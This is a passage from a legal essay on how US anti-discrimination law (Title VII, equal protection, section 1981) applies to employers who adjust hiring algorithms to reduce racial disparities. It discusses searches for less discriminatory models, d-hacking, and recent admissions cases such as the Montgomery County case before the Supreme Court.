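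The models make almost the same number of mistakes in each group, but the kinds of mistakes differ. Model 1 misses a third of the good workers in group B and a fifth of those in group A, while Model 3 misses roughly the same share in both groups.

If the employer uses Model 1 on similar applicants, a rejected applicant from group B can cite the ratio of 0.62 and propose Model 3 as a less discriminatory alternative. If the employer chooses Model 3 because of its ratio, at least 19 people from group A lose interviews they would have gotten under Model 1, and one of them may sue for disparate treatment.

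The claim against Model 3 looks weaker. The employer has not altered anyone's score, and it can apply one cut-off to everyone. The design passage in *Ricci* supports the choice, if it covers comparing drafts of a test by their likely results. Even if a court treated the choice as disparate treatment, the employer would have a defence that New Haven lacked. It could show a strong basis in evidence by proving that Model 3 was an available, equally valid alternative with less impact. This defence works only if Model 3 is still as accurate on new people. A public employer would also have to satisfy the Constitution.

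Black, Koepke and colleagues (2024) also defend such choices in *The Legal Duty to Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms*. They argue that a developer who considers racial impact when choosing among models makes no decision about an individual that depends on race, but concede that training a model to equalise selection rates may raise legal concerns. The reader compiled by Black and Stoyanovich makes the same distinction between using group labels to compare models and using them to enforce a constraint. The distinction weakens when a builder trains thousands of models and keeps the one with the smallest gap, because this does slowly what a penalty does directly. The methods still differ in that the builder who searches trains every candidate without using race and could have ended up with any of them by chance.

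### The missing baseline

Kim builds a causation argument on that element of chance. A person who claims disparate treatment has to link the rejection to race. One way is the "but-for" test, which the Supreme Court described in *Bostock v. Clayton County* (2020) as changing one thing at a time to see whether the outcome changes. Kim argues that the thing to change is the builder's decision to consider race, not the applicant's race in the file. A court would then need to know which model the builder would have made without considering race, and there is no single answer because the builder could have chosen other data, other features or another random sample.

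On this view, the applicant can show at most that their chances fell. Kim adds that nobody could calculate those chances across every plausible model, and that an adjustment may help some white applicants and hurt others. She again compares this to the wider recruitment in *Duffy v. Wolle*.

But the applicant can point to the model this employer would otherwise have used, without having to find the one correct model. The project's records may identify it. Suppose the records show that the builder approved Model 1 for launch, calculated the ratios, and then switched to Model 3. An expert could run both models on the real applicants and list everyone who lost an interview because of the switch. If the employer has no such records, its usual practice may supply the baseline, such as always using the most accurate model or the software's default settings.

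Which argument is stronger depends on the facts. If the three models were finished at the same time and the employer had no rule for breaking ties, an applicant can show only that Models 1 and 2, two of the three possible choices, would have picked them.

How much the two models' selections overlap also matters. Given the figures in the table, Models 1 and 3 could disagree about as few as 38 people or as many as 400. If they disagree about 38, the switch only takes places from 19 people in group A and gives them to 19 in group B, which makes the racial effect hard to deny. If they disagree about 400, 167 people in group A lose places but 148 others in group A gain them, and Kim's comparison with recruitment is much more convincing. The recidivism study suggests that employers shouldn't count on such a large disagreement.

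The missing baseline also helps the employer less under Title VII's other test, which requires the plaintiff to show only that race was a motivating factor. If it was, the employer can limit the remedies by proving that it would have rejected the applicant anyway, so uncertainty about what it would have done counts against it. Kim's better answer to this claim is that considering race while designing a fair procedure is too remote from any individual's rejection to have caused it. That argument does not depend on whether a baseline exists.

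### Stated reasons and automated tuning

Suppose a builder finds that applicants' high school activities account for much of a racial gap, concludes that the activities are irrelevant to the job, and drops them. Kim thinks this should be lawful even though the racial gap prompted the decision. She takes the same view of dropping customer reviews that reflect racial stereotypes.

Software could also remove features correlated with race, or repeatedly change the model's structure and retest it, until the disparity reaches an acceptable level. Kim considers this riskier, even if it drops the same feature and produces an identical model, because the builder may be pursuing only a numerical goal.

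Disparate treatment depends on why someone acted, so the law can treat identical models differently. The builder can still use the software to suggest changes, as long as a person checks each one against the job analysis and records a reason before adopting it. Reasons written after a lawsuit begins would be much less convincing, especially if the software's log lists hundreds of trial models sorted by adverse impact ratio.

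The instruction given to the software also matters legally. "Stop when the ratio reaches 0.8" sets a racial result as the goal. "Of the models that meet our accuracy standard, choose the one with the least impact" should be easier to defend, because it sets no target figure and resembles what an employer validating a test should already do under the Uniform Guidelines. Justice Scalia's concurrence in *Ricci* could still be used against both instructions.

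### The legal risk of four settings

The riskiest common setting is the penalty weight, which controls how strongly training discourages unequal average scores. The formula includes race, and the plaintiff's expert can get an obvious baseline for comparison by setting the penalty to zero and changing nothing else. The employer's best defense is evidence that it chose the weight to correct a measured bias in its supervisors' ratings, not to pass the four-fifths rule.

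Feature selection is easier to defend because the builder can often give a reason connected with the job or the data, such as that a feature is unreliable, out of date or irrelevant. The defence is weakest when a feature predicts performance well in every group and the builder's only reason for removing it is that the groups differ on it.

The stopping point has no meaning in terms of the job. Training proceeds in rounds, and builders commonly stop when the error on held-out records no longer falls. Suppose the results are as follows:

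| Rounds of training | Error | Adverse impact ratio |
|---|---|---|
| 40 | 20.1% | 0.80 |
| 50 | 20.0% | 0.74 |
| 60 | 20.1% | 0.70 |

The usual rule selects the model after 50 rounds. A builder who takes the earlier model because of its ratio departs from a clear baseline and can't offer a job-related reason. But the loss of accuracy is trivial, and an applicant has no obvious right to a model trained for ten more rounds. The builder would do better to write a general tie-breaking rule in advance, such as choosing the model with the smallest gap among those within 0.2 points of the lowest error. The same rule could cover models that differ only in their random starting points.

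Using one cut-off for all applicants does not violate the ban on different cut-offs by race. An employer can set it from old records, with some attention to the likely ratio, before scoring any applicants. Changing it after seeing their results is much riskier because of the discussion of banding in *Ricci*. The employer should also set the cut-off before comparing models, since it can change which one has the best ratio. Simson, Pfisterer and Kern (2024) showed how much such decisions matter by changing only how they evaluated a single model, which produced widely different values of the same fairness measure. A dishonest builder could choose an evaluation that makes a poor model look fair.

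### How a search runs

A less discriminatory algorithm is a model that performs as well as the original but has a smaller gap in selection rates between groups. Black and colleagues argue that one almost always exists when a model has a disparate impact. They also think looking for one takes fairly little extra work, because developers already train many versions of a model to find the most accurate.

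The developer begins the search by deciding how to measure performance and what difference is small enough to ignore. It then trains models with different features, settings and ways of handling missing information. It discards those that perform too poorly, compares selection rates among the rest, and checks the chosen model on records it has not used before. Black and colleagues also want the developer to record why it stopped searching.

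The effort required depends on what the developer changes. Software that already tries many settings can easily report the disparity for each. Collecting new records or features takes more effort, but the improvement in accuracy may justify it. Sometimes the developer can create a new target variable from data it already has. Black and colleagues cite models trained on US tax records, which had less disparate impact when they predicted how much money an audit would recover instead of whether someone had committed fraud.

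The review of the lending company Upstart applied this kind of search in practice, covering both features and settings. The monitor, civil rights law firm Relman Colfax, calculated the margin of uncertainty in Upstart's own performance measure and treated any model within that margin as equally good. Several less discriminatory models qualified. Upstart replied that the monitor's approach "would unacceptably compromise the accuracy of its models", and the two sides never agreed on what counted as equal performance.

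Both had a point. Upstart had been willing to use a model whose performance it knew only to within that margin. But the margin measures uncertainty about a model's accuracy, and two models within it can still differ in how accurate they are. If a model classifies 800 of 1,000 people correctly, the margin is about 2.5 percentage points either way, so a model with 78% accuracy would count as equal to one with 80%. With only 100 test records, the margin is about 8 points, and the employer would have to accept much less accurate alternatives. Comparing the models on the same people is more precise, because only the people they classify differently affect the difference in accuracy.

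### Whether section 703(k) requires a search

Section 703(k) does not clearly require anyone to search for a less discriminatory alternative, and it leaves the complaining party to demonstrate that one exists. Cen, Karthik and colleagues (2025) explain in *Audits Under Resource, Data, and Access Constraints* why few applicants could do this. An applicant would seemingly have to train a rival model without the employer's data or computing power, while the developer withheld the original as a trade secret.

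Black and colleagues look for a duty in the previous step, where the employer must prove business necessity. They argue that a model isn't necessary if reasonable effort would have uncovered an equally accurate one with less disparate impact. Soon after *Griggs*, a federal appeals court held in *Robinson v. Lorillard* that an employer had to show there was no acceptable alternative. In *Albemarle Paper Co. v. Moody* (1975), the Supreme Court said the complaining party could show one, and Congress adopted that rule in 1991. But the Supreme Court did not expressly reject *Lorillard*, and in *EEOC v. Dial Corp.* (2006) another appeals court still treated alternatives as part of the employer's burden.

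This is a respectable argument, but the statute's text weighs against it. Congress made alternatives a separate step and put the burden on the applicant. That step would have little purpose if employers already had to rule out every alternative. Black and colleagues avoid part of this difficulty by asking employers only for a reasonable search, so an applicant could still offer a model the search had missed.

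Section 703(k) applies to employers, employment agencies and unions, so a vendor that only sells software may not be covered. The employer is responsible for the results but often can't retrain the model, so it would have to require the vendor by contract to search for alternative models.

Employers also have an advantage under the present rule if they don't search for alternative models. An employer that finds Model 3 but keeps Model 1 has created the applicant's best evidence, while one that never searched can say it didn't refuse any alternative. A duty to search would remove much of that advantage.

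Cen and colleagues propose a way for applicants to make their case without building a rival model. Applicants would estimate the frontier, the best performance achievable at each level of disparity, by training as few as seven small models and extrapolating to the size of the disputed one. If the disputed model falls well short of the frontier, better models should exist. The researchers have tested the method only on synthetic data. Courts also want evidence that an alternative would actually reduce the impact, and they may find an extrapolated curve too hypothetical. The method might be more useful for persuading a judge to order access to the model.

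### How much the mathematics allows

Laufer, Raghavan and Barocas (2024) show in *What Constitutes a Less Discriminatory Algorithm?* that accuracy and equal selection rates conflict only above a certain level of accuracy, although employers sometimes argue that they always conflict. In the trainee example, a perfect model would pick 400 people from group A and 60 from group B, a selection-rate ratio of 0.6. The way to equalise the rates with the fewest mistakes is to pick another 40 people from group B, all of whom did badly. Those 40 mistakes reduce accuracy to 96%. So for any model with an accuracy of 96% or less, some set of decisions is at least as accurate and selects both groups at the same rate.

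Hiring models are rarely that accurate, so an employer can't plausibly claim that an improvement is mathematically impossible. But the calculation assumes that someone already knows who will succeed, so it doesn't show that a builder could reach those decisions using the facts in an application.

Laufer and colleagues also proved that finding the least discriminatory model is NP-hard, so no known method can solve every large case in a reasonable time. But a builder with full information about the population can efficiently get as close to the best model as it wants. If the law counts only significant improvements as alternatives, an employer that gets close enough faces little legal risk from missing the best one.

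### Gains that disappear on new data

A bigger problem is that a model can look fair by luck. Suppose 100 models all have a true ratio of 0.74, and the builder tests each on a different random sample of 800 people from group A and 200 from group B. The best result would be about 0.93 by chance alone. When the employer uses that model on new applicants, the ratio should fall to about 0.74.

DSI Scholars (2022), a research programme at Columbia University, described d-hacking as searching many models for the least discriminatory one and finding a result that does not carry over to new data. *D-Hacking* (Black, Gillis and Hall, 2024) demonstrated the effect and recommended policies to prevent it.

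A rejected applicant can also d-hack. Laufer and colleagues describe a rule that selects every successful person in the employer's old records and every new applicant. The rule is perfectly accurate on the old data and has no disparity on the new data, but it is useless. An applicant's expert could make a subtler version of this mistake by choosing a model after seeing the employer's real results. Laufer and colleagues therefore define an alternative by its reasonably projected performance, not by its scores on existing data alone.

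They also tested how well an honest search works. They repeatedly trained 100 models, chose the one with the smallest gap in selection rates on one set of records, and measured it on another. One dataset was a US census file used to predict income, and the other was a much smaller German credit file. (A random forest is a collection of decision trees that vote.)

| Data and type of model | Change in the gap on new data (percentage points) | How often the search chose the model that proved best |
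|---|---|---|
| Census, decision tree | −4.5 | 73% |
| Census, logistic regression | −1.7 | 64% |
| Census, random forest, new samples | −1.0 | 37% |
| Census, random forest, new random seeds | −0.6 | 30% |
| German credit, all four searches | −1.4 to +0.15 (none significant) | 0.4% to 1.8% |

The gains on the census data are real but mostly small, and only logistic regression had a statistically significant loss of performance. On the German data, the search found the best of 100 models about 1% of the time, which is no better than choosing one at random. The initial model for that data also had very little disparity to remove.

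Even in the successful searches, the model that later proved best was often rejected. Laufer and colleagues conclude that it may be unwise to punish a firm simply for considering and rejecting a less discriminatory model. Under section 703(k), a record of that rejection could look like a refusal to adopt an alternative practice. A court should consider what the employer could have known when it chose.

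The amount of data also affects whether anyone can prove that an alternative exists. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) offers a statistical test that assumes there is none unless the data show otherwise. With few records, the test will often fail to reject that assumption, which favours the employer. The definition is also strict. An alternative must be at least as accurate for each group, so Model 3 narrowly fails as an alternative to Model 1 because it makes one more mistake about group B.

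### When to stop

A search could go on forever, so Hays, Laufer and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical Guarantees in the Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms*, devised a stopping rule. The builder keeps retraining until the expected reduction in the gap from one more model is no longer worth the cost. It can't know that reduction, but it can calculate an upper limit. After *t* models, the chance that the next one beats the best so far is at most:

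1 − ((t − 1) ÷ δ + 1)^(−1 ÷ (t − 1))

Here δ is the risk of error the builder accepts, such as 5%. After 61 models, the limit on the chance that the next model has a smaller gap is about 11%. If the smallest gap so far is 10 percentage points, the next model can reduce it by at most 10, so the expected gain is at most 1.1 points. After 1,001 models, that limit falls to about 0.1 points. The builder can show this calculation to a court as evidence that it searched long enough.

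In experiments on income, employment and mortgage data, training more models stopped producing real gains much sooner. After about 60 models, each new one reduced the disparity by only hundredths of a percent, and in several cases fewer than ten models were enough. The researchers estimated that training all their models, about four million, would cost $165 on rented servers. The disparity often varied by about 20% between the best and worst models, while accuracy usually varied by less than 5%. Retraining with a toolkit that limits the disparity between groups lowered it overall, but it still varied substantially between runs.

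None of these data came from job applicants, and Hays and colleagues expect larger datasets to produce less variation and smaller gains. Their guarantee covers only repeated runs of one training procedure. An employer could train a thousand models on its recruiters' biased decisions and correctly certify that training one more would bring almost no further gain, even though models trained to predict job performance might have removed much of the gap.

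## 2023–2026: Neutral rules chosen for their racial effect

A screening model adjusted during training applies one rule to every applicant, but the builder may have chosen that rule partly for its effect on racial groups. Constitutional law recognises two ways a government can discriminate. It can classify people by race, as state job offices did when they converted scores with a different table for each race, or it can adopt a facially neutral rule (one that doesn't mention race) for a racial purpose. An adjusted model normally doesn't classify applicants by race, so a rejected applicant would have to prove a racial purpose. The leading recent cases on proving such a purpose concern selective public schools that changed their admissions criteria, allegedly to change the racial mix of their students.

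Courts evaluate neutral rules chosen for their racial effect under two Supreme Court decisions. In *Village of Arlington Heights v. Metropolitan Housing Development Corp.* (1977), the Court held that unequal results alone do not violate the Equal Protection Clause, and that a challenger must prove a discriminatory purpose. Judges look for evidence of that purpose in the history of the decision, the events leading up to it, departures from normal procedure, officials' statements and the rule's effect. Under *Personnel Administrator of Massachusetts v. Feeney* (1979), officials have such a purpose if they acted at least partly "because of" the rule's harm to a group, not merely "in spite of" it.

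A city that picks its most accurate model, knowing that the model will advance fewer white applicants, acts in spite of that effect. If the number of interviews is fixed, a city that picks a model in order to advance more Black applicants must advance fewer applicants from other groups, though it can say that it wanted only to help Black applicants.

### What Students for Fair Admissions decided

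Harvard and the University of North Carolina let admissions staff see applicants' race and take it into account. At Harvard, race tipped the decision for a significant share of the Black and Hispanic applicants who got in. In June 2023 the Supreme Court held in *Students for Fair Admissions v. Harvard* that both universities' programs were unlawful. Chief Justice Roberts wrote that the programs relied on racial stereotypes and had no end date, and that courts had no way to measure whether the universities had reached their goals. He also rejected the universities' claim that race never counted against anyone, because places are limited and an advantage for some applicants is a disadvantage for the rest.

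Giving a screening model each applicant's race so that it can favour one group would be very similar. The ruling is harder to apply when race is used during training, but two of Roberts's statements could support a challenge to that use. He repeated that racial balancing, or aiming for a particular racial mix, is "patently unconstitutional", and a penalty that pushes selection rates towards equality arguably has that aim. He also wrote that "what cannot be done directly cannot be done indirectly".

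The context of the second statement limits what it proves. Roberts had just said that universities could consider an applicant's essay about how race had affected their life, and he was warning them not to use essays to bring back the preferences the Court had struck down. Neither university had adopted a neutral rule for its racial effect, so the Court did not rule on one. Justice Kavanaugh, who joined the majority, wrote separately that governments and universities could still address the effects of past discrimination without classifying people by race.

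The majority did not discuss employment either. Justice Gorsuch pointed out in a concurrence that Title VII uses much the same language as Title VI, which covers recipients of federal funds and which the Court had applied to Harvard.

### Fairfax County and Boston

Thomas Jefferson High School for Science and Technology, in Fairfax County, Virginia, used to select students largely by standardised tests. In 2020 the school board dropped the tests. It reserved places for students from each public middle school, equal in number to 1.5% of that school's eighth-grade class, and gave applicants credit for circumstances such as poverty or still learning English. Evaluators did not know applicants' race. Within a year, the Asian American share of offers fell from about 73% to about 54%, while the Black, Hispanic and white shares rose.

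A district judge concluded from officials' emails and text messages that the board had wanted to change the school's racial makeup, and ruled for the parents who had sued. In May 2023 the Fourth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Maryland, Virginia and three other states, reversed his decision by two to one. King and Heytens (2023), the judges in the majority, compared Asian American students' share of offers with their share of applicants, not with their share of offers the year before. These students made up about 49% of applicants and received 54% of offers, so the majority found no disparate impact on them. It also held that the parents could not prove intent to harm Asian American students.

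The majority had a good reason not to measure the new policy against the previous year's results. If those results were the standard, a school could never replace a bad test without seeming to harm whichever group had done best on it, and an employer replacing a bad model would have the same problem. But comparing offers with the applicant pool doesn't measure the new policy's effect on anyone. Judge Rushing objected in dissent that governments could now pass neutral laws "explicitly motivated by racial discrimination" as long as the targeted group ended up no worse off than others. *Petition for Writ of Certiorari* (Roper, Kieser and colleagues, 2026) quotes that passage on behalf of parents in a later case from Maryland.

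Boston suspended the entrance exam for its three selective "exam schools" during the COVID-19 pandemic. It filled 20% of the places by grades citywide and the rest by grades within each postal district, starting with the poorest districts. The white share of places fell from 40% to 31%, and the Asian American share from 21% to 18%. The evidence of prejudice was more direct than in Fairfax. The chair of the school committee had mocked Asian names at a public hearing, and a district judge found that three of the committee's seven members "harbored some form of racial animus". The First Circuit, which covers most of New England, nevertheless ruled for the city in December 2023 because white and Asian American students were still overrepresented at the schools.

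The Supreme Court declined to hear either case in 2024. Justice Alito, joined by Justice Thomas, dissented both times. In the Fairfax case he imagined a high school where 15% of the students are Black and ten of the twelve basketball players are Black. The principal tells the coach that the team has too many Black players, and the coach removes five of them on a neutral pretext. The team is still about 42% Black, well above the 15% in the school, so under the Fourth Circuit's reasoning, Alito argued, nobody has suffered discrimination. In the Boston case Justice Gorsuch shared many of Alito's concerns but thought the case less pressing because the city had already replaced its policy.

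Two other appeals courts have since rejected that reasoning. New York City expanded a route for low-income students into its specialised high schools and limited which middle schools qualified. The changes shut some Asian American students out of a fifth of the places, but total Asian American admissions rose in some years. In 2024 the Second Circuit let a challenge proceed, holding that a racially motivated policy does not escape strict scrutiny "because it underperforms in an unconstitutional mission". In 2026 the Third Circuit held in a Philadelphia case that evidence about a whole group is one way, but not the only way, to prove a discriminatory effect.

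All four appeals courts require both a discriminatory purpose and a discriminatory effect, but they disagree about what counts as an effect. That disagreement can decide a case. New York could probably have ended the lawsuit early under the Fourth Circuit's approach. *Supreme Court To Tackle Admissions Bias Circuit Split*, Law360's report on the Maryland case, describes a conflict between these courts. Montgomery County's lawyers, Barley, Sagar and McKay (2026), argue in *Brief in Opposition* that there is no conflict because the courts all require both purpose and effect.

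### The Montgomery County case

Montgomery County, a suburb of Washington, D.C., has four selective "magnet" programs for middle school students. It used to choose students by grades, an aptitude test and teachers' recommendations. By 2013–14, nearly half the students in the programs were Asian American. In 2016 consultants reported large racial disparities in admissions and recommended new criteria.

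Starting in 2017, the county compared each student's test scores with those of students at schools with similar poverty levels. It also considered whether an applicant's local school had at least 20 similarly strong students, enough for an advanced class there. At the science program in Takoma Park, the Asian American share of invitations fell from 45.6% in the three years before the change to 31.5% in the three years after. Before the change, one board member had argued against expanding the programs "blindly", saying the results would then stay the same.

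A parents' group, the Association for Education Fairness, sued in September 2020. By then the county was replacing the new process with a lottery, because the pandemic had made it hard to hold the aptitude test. To enter the lottery, a student has to reach the 85th percentile on a standardised test, again compared with students at schools with similar poverty levels. As ABC News' *Supreme Court to hear case on race in middle school admissions* (2026) explains, students at more affluent schools, where Asian American students are concentrated, need higher scores. Roper and colleagues put the mathematics cut-off at the 93rd percentile countywide for students at the lowest-poverty schools and the 60th for students at the highest-poverty schools. In the lottery's first year, the Asian American share of admitted students fell at two of the programs and rose at the other two.

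The score conversion is similar to race norming, but it uses the school's poverty level instead of the student's race. An employer could do something similar in a screening model by ranking applicants only against others from the same kind of college.

In 2021 a district judge let the parents' original lawsuit proceed. After they amended it to challenge the lottery, she dismissed it in 2022 for two reasons. Asian American students still won more than their share of places, and the parents had alleged no facts suggesting that the county chose the lottery for a racial purpose. On 3 February 2026, three Fourth Circuit judges affirmed the dismissal in an unpublished decision, *Association for Education Fairness v. Montgomery County Board of Education*, because there was no disparate impact. The parents conceded that they could not meet the standard from the Fairfax case, which the judges had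 no power to overrule.

On 19 October 2026 the Supreme Court agreed to hear the case. The parents had asked whether a challenger must show a disparate impact before a court may consider evidence of intent. The justices substituted a narrower question, according to the docket in *Association for Education Fairness v. Montgomery County Board of Education* (2026). They will decide whether someone who challenges a neutral admissions policy as racially discriminatory must show that the targeted group as a whole did worse than its share of the applicant pool would predict. The Court could answer no without deciding what other kind of effect a challenger must prove.

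By early December 2026 the Supreme Court had not set a date for argument. The county's main brief is due on 19 January 2027, and the case is not on the Court's calendar *For the Session Beginning January 11, 2027* (2026), so the argument will probably be in February at the earliest. Even if the parents win, the county may get the lawsuit dismissed, because the Fourth Circuit has not yet reviewed the district judge's finding that the parents alleged no facts suggesting a racial purpose.

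### Arguments for and against relying on purpose

Alito's basketball example is the best argument for treating a racial purpose as enough on its own. The coach has removed five players because they are Black, and the success of the other Black players does not undo the harm to those five. The Equal Protection Clause protects individuals, so it is odd to make someone prove that enough other members of their group suffered too. The usual tests for purpose also have to apply in the same way whichever racial group a rule is meant to disadvantage. If a city picked a feature because it would keep Black applicants out, few people would excuse the city on the ground that Black applicants still got more than their share of interviews.

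A neutral rule can also have much of the effect of a racial classification. In the earlier example, two-thirds of the applicants from the east of a city belonged to group B, so giving everyone from the east four extra points was a rough way of giving points to group B. If the employer chose those points for that reason, it is hard to see why leaving race out of the formula should protect the employer.

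The best argument for allowing these rules is that courts applying strict scrutiny have long required governments to consider whether a race-neutral measure would achieve their goal before classifying people by race. In *City of Richmond v. J.A. Croson Co.* (1989), the Supreme Court faulted Richmond for reserving contracts for minority-owned firms without considering neutral ways to increase their participation, such as making it easier for all small firms to bid. That requirement makes little sense if choosing a neutral measure for the same purpose is just as unlawful. Judge Heytens made this point in the Fairfax case, and wrote that it would be a bait-and-switch for courts to condemn such measures now.

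A broad purpose test would also threaten ordinary compliance with Title VII. Suppose Duke Power had dropped its diploma requirement because the requirement kept Black employees out of the better jobs. The company would have acted because of a racial effect, but *Griggs* required it to justify or drop the requirement for much the same reason.

An older objection to judging purpose comes from *Palmer v. Thompson* (1971), in which the Supreme Court allowed Jackson, Mississippi, to close its public swimming pools instead of integrating them. The Court was reluctant to strike down a law because of bad motives, since legislators could pass it again for better ones. Later decisions, including *Arlington Heights*, made purpose central, so *Palmer* is now weak support for the objection. The possibility of passing a rule again also matters less to a job applicant who wants compensation for a place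 already lost.

The Fourth Circuit's applicant-pool test is hard to defend against Alito's example, but the example doesn't show that every race-conscious choice is discriminatory. The coach had no basketball reason for removing anyone, whereas a builder who removes an unreliable feature after noticing its racial effect has a job-related reason. The builder is also closer to giving everyone the fair opportunity described in the *Ricci* passage on test design. A sensible rule would require the challenger to show that the employer was aiming for a racial result and that at least some people lost places because of the choice. The rulings on New York and Philadelphia fit that approach better than those on Fairfax and Boston.

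### What a ruling would mean for a city's model

Suppose a city has 1,000 applicants for 460 interviews. It replaces its screening model because applicants from group B have done badly.

| | Share of applicants | Interviews, old model | Interviews, new model | Share of interviews, new model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group A (600 applicants) | 60% | 270 | 270 | 59% |
| Group B (200 applicants) | 20% | 60 | 90 | 20% |
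| Group C (200 applicants) | 20% | 130 | 100 | 22% |

Group C loses 30 interviews because of the change. Under the Fourth Circuit's test, people from group C would have no constitutional claim, because the group makes up 20% of the applicants and still gets 22% of the interviews. Group A lost no interviews, but it would count as the group that did badly under the test because its share of interviews is slightly below its share of applicants.

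If the Supreme Court keeps this test, a city could adjust a model to give every group the same selection rate without giving the previously most successful group a constitutional claim, regardless of what city officials wrote in their emails. This is because a group's share of interviews exceeds its share of applicants exactly when its selection rate is higher than the overall rate. Barley and colleagues argue that the Fairfax decision did not set a fixed threshold, so other evidence of an effect might still count.

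The city would still have to comply with Title VII, which also protects individuals. In *Connecticut v. Teal* (1982), Connecticut defended a promotion test that had a disparate impact on Black candidates by pointing out that, in the end, it had promoted them at a higher rate than white candidates. The Supreme Court held that this overall result did not defeat the claims of Black employees who had failed the test. *Teal* was a disparate-impact case, but by the same reasoning, group C's success would not justify intentionally turning away one of its members because of race.

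If the Court rejects the test, more lawsuits will depend on why the city changed its model. Applicants could prove a loss more easily than the families in the school cases did, because they could compare the two models' selections. The city would then have to explain the switch, and a documented flaw in the old model, such as its use of supervisors' biased ratings, would help the city a great deal. In *Mullin v. Doe* (2026), the Supreme Court thought challengers were unlikely to prove that race had motivated the end of temporary protection for Haitian immigrants, despite officials' offensive remarks, because the government had a strong race-neutral explanation.

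A written tie-breaking rule that selects the model with the smallest racial gap would become riskier for a city, because it puts a racial aim on record. A cautious city could first find and fix problems with the data or the target variable, and only then check the effect on each group.

If a court found a racial purpose, the city could try to show that it would have chosen the same model anyway. If it could not show this, it would have to satisfy strict scrutiny. *Students for Fair Admissions* left room for remedying specific, identified discrimination that broke the law, but Kim thought few public bodies could use this defence. The city could also argue that it needed to avoid disparate-impact liability under Title VII. *Ricci* left open whether that would satisfy the Constitution.

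### Private employers and section 1981

The Equal Protection Clause does not apply to private employers, so a ruling on Montgomery County would not directly control their models. But lower courts could borrow a new approach to purpose from that ruling when they decide whether adjusting a model is disparate treatment under Title VII, just as the Supreme Court took *Ricci*'s strong-basis test from constitutional cases. Law360's *Justices Poised To Scrutinize Bias Test Disfavored By Trump* also suggests that the case could affect employment disparate-impact law, which the Trump administration has been trying to eliminate.

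The closest link between equal protection law and private hiring is section 1981, a federal statute from 1866 that gives everyone the same right to make contracts as white citizens. It applies to private employers' employment contracts, and white people can sue under it. The Supreme Court has said that intentional racial discrimination that violates the Equal Protection Clause also violates section 1981. The Montgomery County parents sued partly under section 1981, according to the Fourth Circuit. A broad ruling against neutral rules chosen for their racial effect could therefore reach a private employer's model through section 1981 without any change to Title VII.

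A rejected applicant can sue under section 1981 without first complaining to the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, and usually has four years to do so. Section 1981 also has no limit on damages, whereas Title VII caps compensatory and punitive damages at $300,000 per person even for the largest employers. But section 1981 doesn't cover sex discrimination or allow disparate-impact claims based on race.

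Section 1981 also requires stronger proof of causation. In *Comcast v. National Association of African American-Owned Media* (2020), the Supreme Court held that a plaintiff must show they would not have lost out if race had played no part. Kim's point that there may be no single model to compare with therefore helps an employer more here than under Title VII's motivating-factor test, unless the employer's records supply the comparison.

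### Muldrow and Ames

Two recent Supreme Court decisions make Title VII lawsuits easier for applicants from majority groups. *Muldrow v. City of St. Louis* (2024) concerned a police sergeant who said her department had transferred her because she was a woman. She kept her rank and pay but lost a regular schedule and the use of a police car. The lower courts had required her to show significant harm, but the Supreme Court held that she needed to show only some harm to a term or condition of her employment.

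*Muldrow* helps outside applicants whom a model screens out of a job less, because a refusal to hire was already serious enough to support a lawsuit. It should help existing employees more, for example if an adjusted model sends them to a longer assessment or leaves them off a training list. It also weakens the argument that losing a small advantage in an internal competition is too minor to support a lawsuit. The employee still has to prove that the employer treated them worse because of race or sex.

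*Ames v. Ohio Department of Youth Services* (2025) removed a different obstacle, a rule in some appeals courts that majority-group plaintiffs must offer extra evidence that their employer was the unusual one that discriminates against the majority. Marlean Ames, a heterosexual woman, said that her employer had denied her a promotion and then demoted her in favour of gay colleagues. The Supreme Court unanimously rejected the rule because Title VII protects every individual in the same way. A white man who loses an interview because of an adjusted model now faces the same standard of proof as any other plaintiff, wherever he sues.

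Neither decision addresses what counts as discrimination during a model's design. If Kim is right that many adjustments treat nobody worse because of race, these lawsuits should still fail, but employers may have to defend against more of them and produce their records.

### The Justice Department's position on proxies

In a July 2025 memo, Attorney General Pam Bondi issued Justice Department guidance for organisations that receive federal funds. Under the guidance, neutral criteria are unlawful if an organisation designs or applies them intending to help or harm people because of race, sex or another protected trait. Its examples include requirements for "cultural competence" or "lived experience", and recruiting from particular places or institutions because of their racial makeup.

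This position depends on purpose and does not require the harmed group to fall below any share of the applicant pool. It could cover a builder who adds a feature such as home district to raise one group's scores. Removing a proxy is harder to classify, but a builder who does so only to raise group B's selection rate appears to have the intent the guidance condemns. According to the guidance, organisations should record a legitimate reason for any criterion that may be correlated with a protected trait, which is sensible advice for a builder whatever the courts decide.

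The guidance doesn't bind courts or change Title VII. It matters in practice because the department can investigate and sue, and because employers risk losing federal money. It is in some tension with Kim's use of recruitment cases to defend changes to training data. The employer in *Duffy v. Wolle* advertised nationally and did not target places by their racial makeup. The department is therefore less likely to object to a builder who collects more records from every region than to one who collects them only from neighbourhoods or colleges chosen because most people there belong to group B.

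## 2023–2026: Duties to test for and reduce disparate impact

An employer that has adjusted a screening model can argue in court that it was trying to comply with disparate-impact law, but this defense is weaker when that law demands less. Under *Ricci*, an employer that has treated people differently by race needs a strong basis in evidence for believing that it would otherwise have been liable for disparate impact. If applicants can rarely win disparate-impact claims, employers will rarely have that evidence. An employer without it could still argue, as Kim does, that its adjustment treated nobody worse because of race and so needs no justification, but if the court disagreed, the employer could not rely on the compliance defense instead.

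Between 2023 and 2026, the federal government stopped encouraging employers to reduce disparate impact and began warning them about how they did it. Over the same period, several states and New York City added their own duties.

### The EEOC's 2023 advice and its withdrawal

In May 2023 the EEOC published a short set of questions and answers on software and algorithms used to select employees. The agency said that the Uniform Guidelines cover these tools, that employers may be responsible for tools built by vendors, and that passing the four-fifths rule doesn't guarantee that a tool is lawful. It said that an employer could take steps to reduce an adverse impact it found while developing a tool, or choose a different tool. It added that an employer might be liable if it did not adopt a less discriminatory algorithm that it had considered during development.

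With this advice, the EEOC came close to endorsing the adjustment of a screening model before launch. But the advice was not binding, and the agency did not explain whether it meant dropping a feature, penalising unequal scores or something else. The EEOC removed the document from its website in January 2025, days after President Trump took office.

In April 2025 Trump ordered the EEOC and other agencies to give disparate-impact enforcement a low priority (JURIST, *DOJ legal opinion challenges EEOC 'disparate impact' policies*, 2026). A Justice Department press release quotes the order's claim that disparate-impact liability creates "a near insurmountable presumption" of discrimination wherever groups' outcomes differ. That overstates the law, because an applicant who shows a disparity has completed only the first of the three steps in section 703(k).

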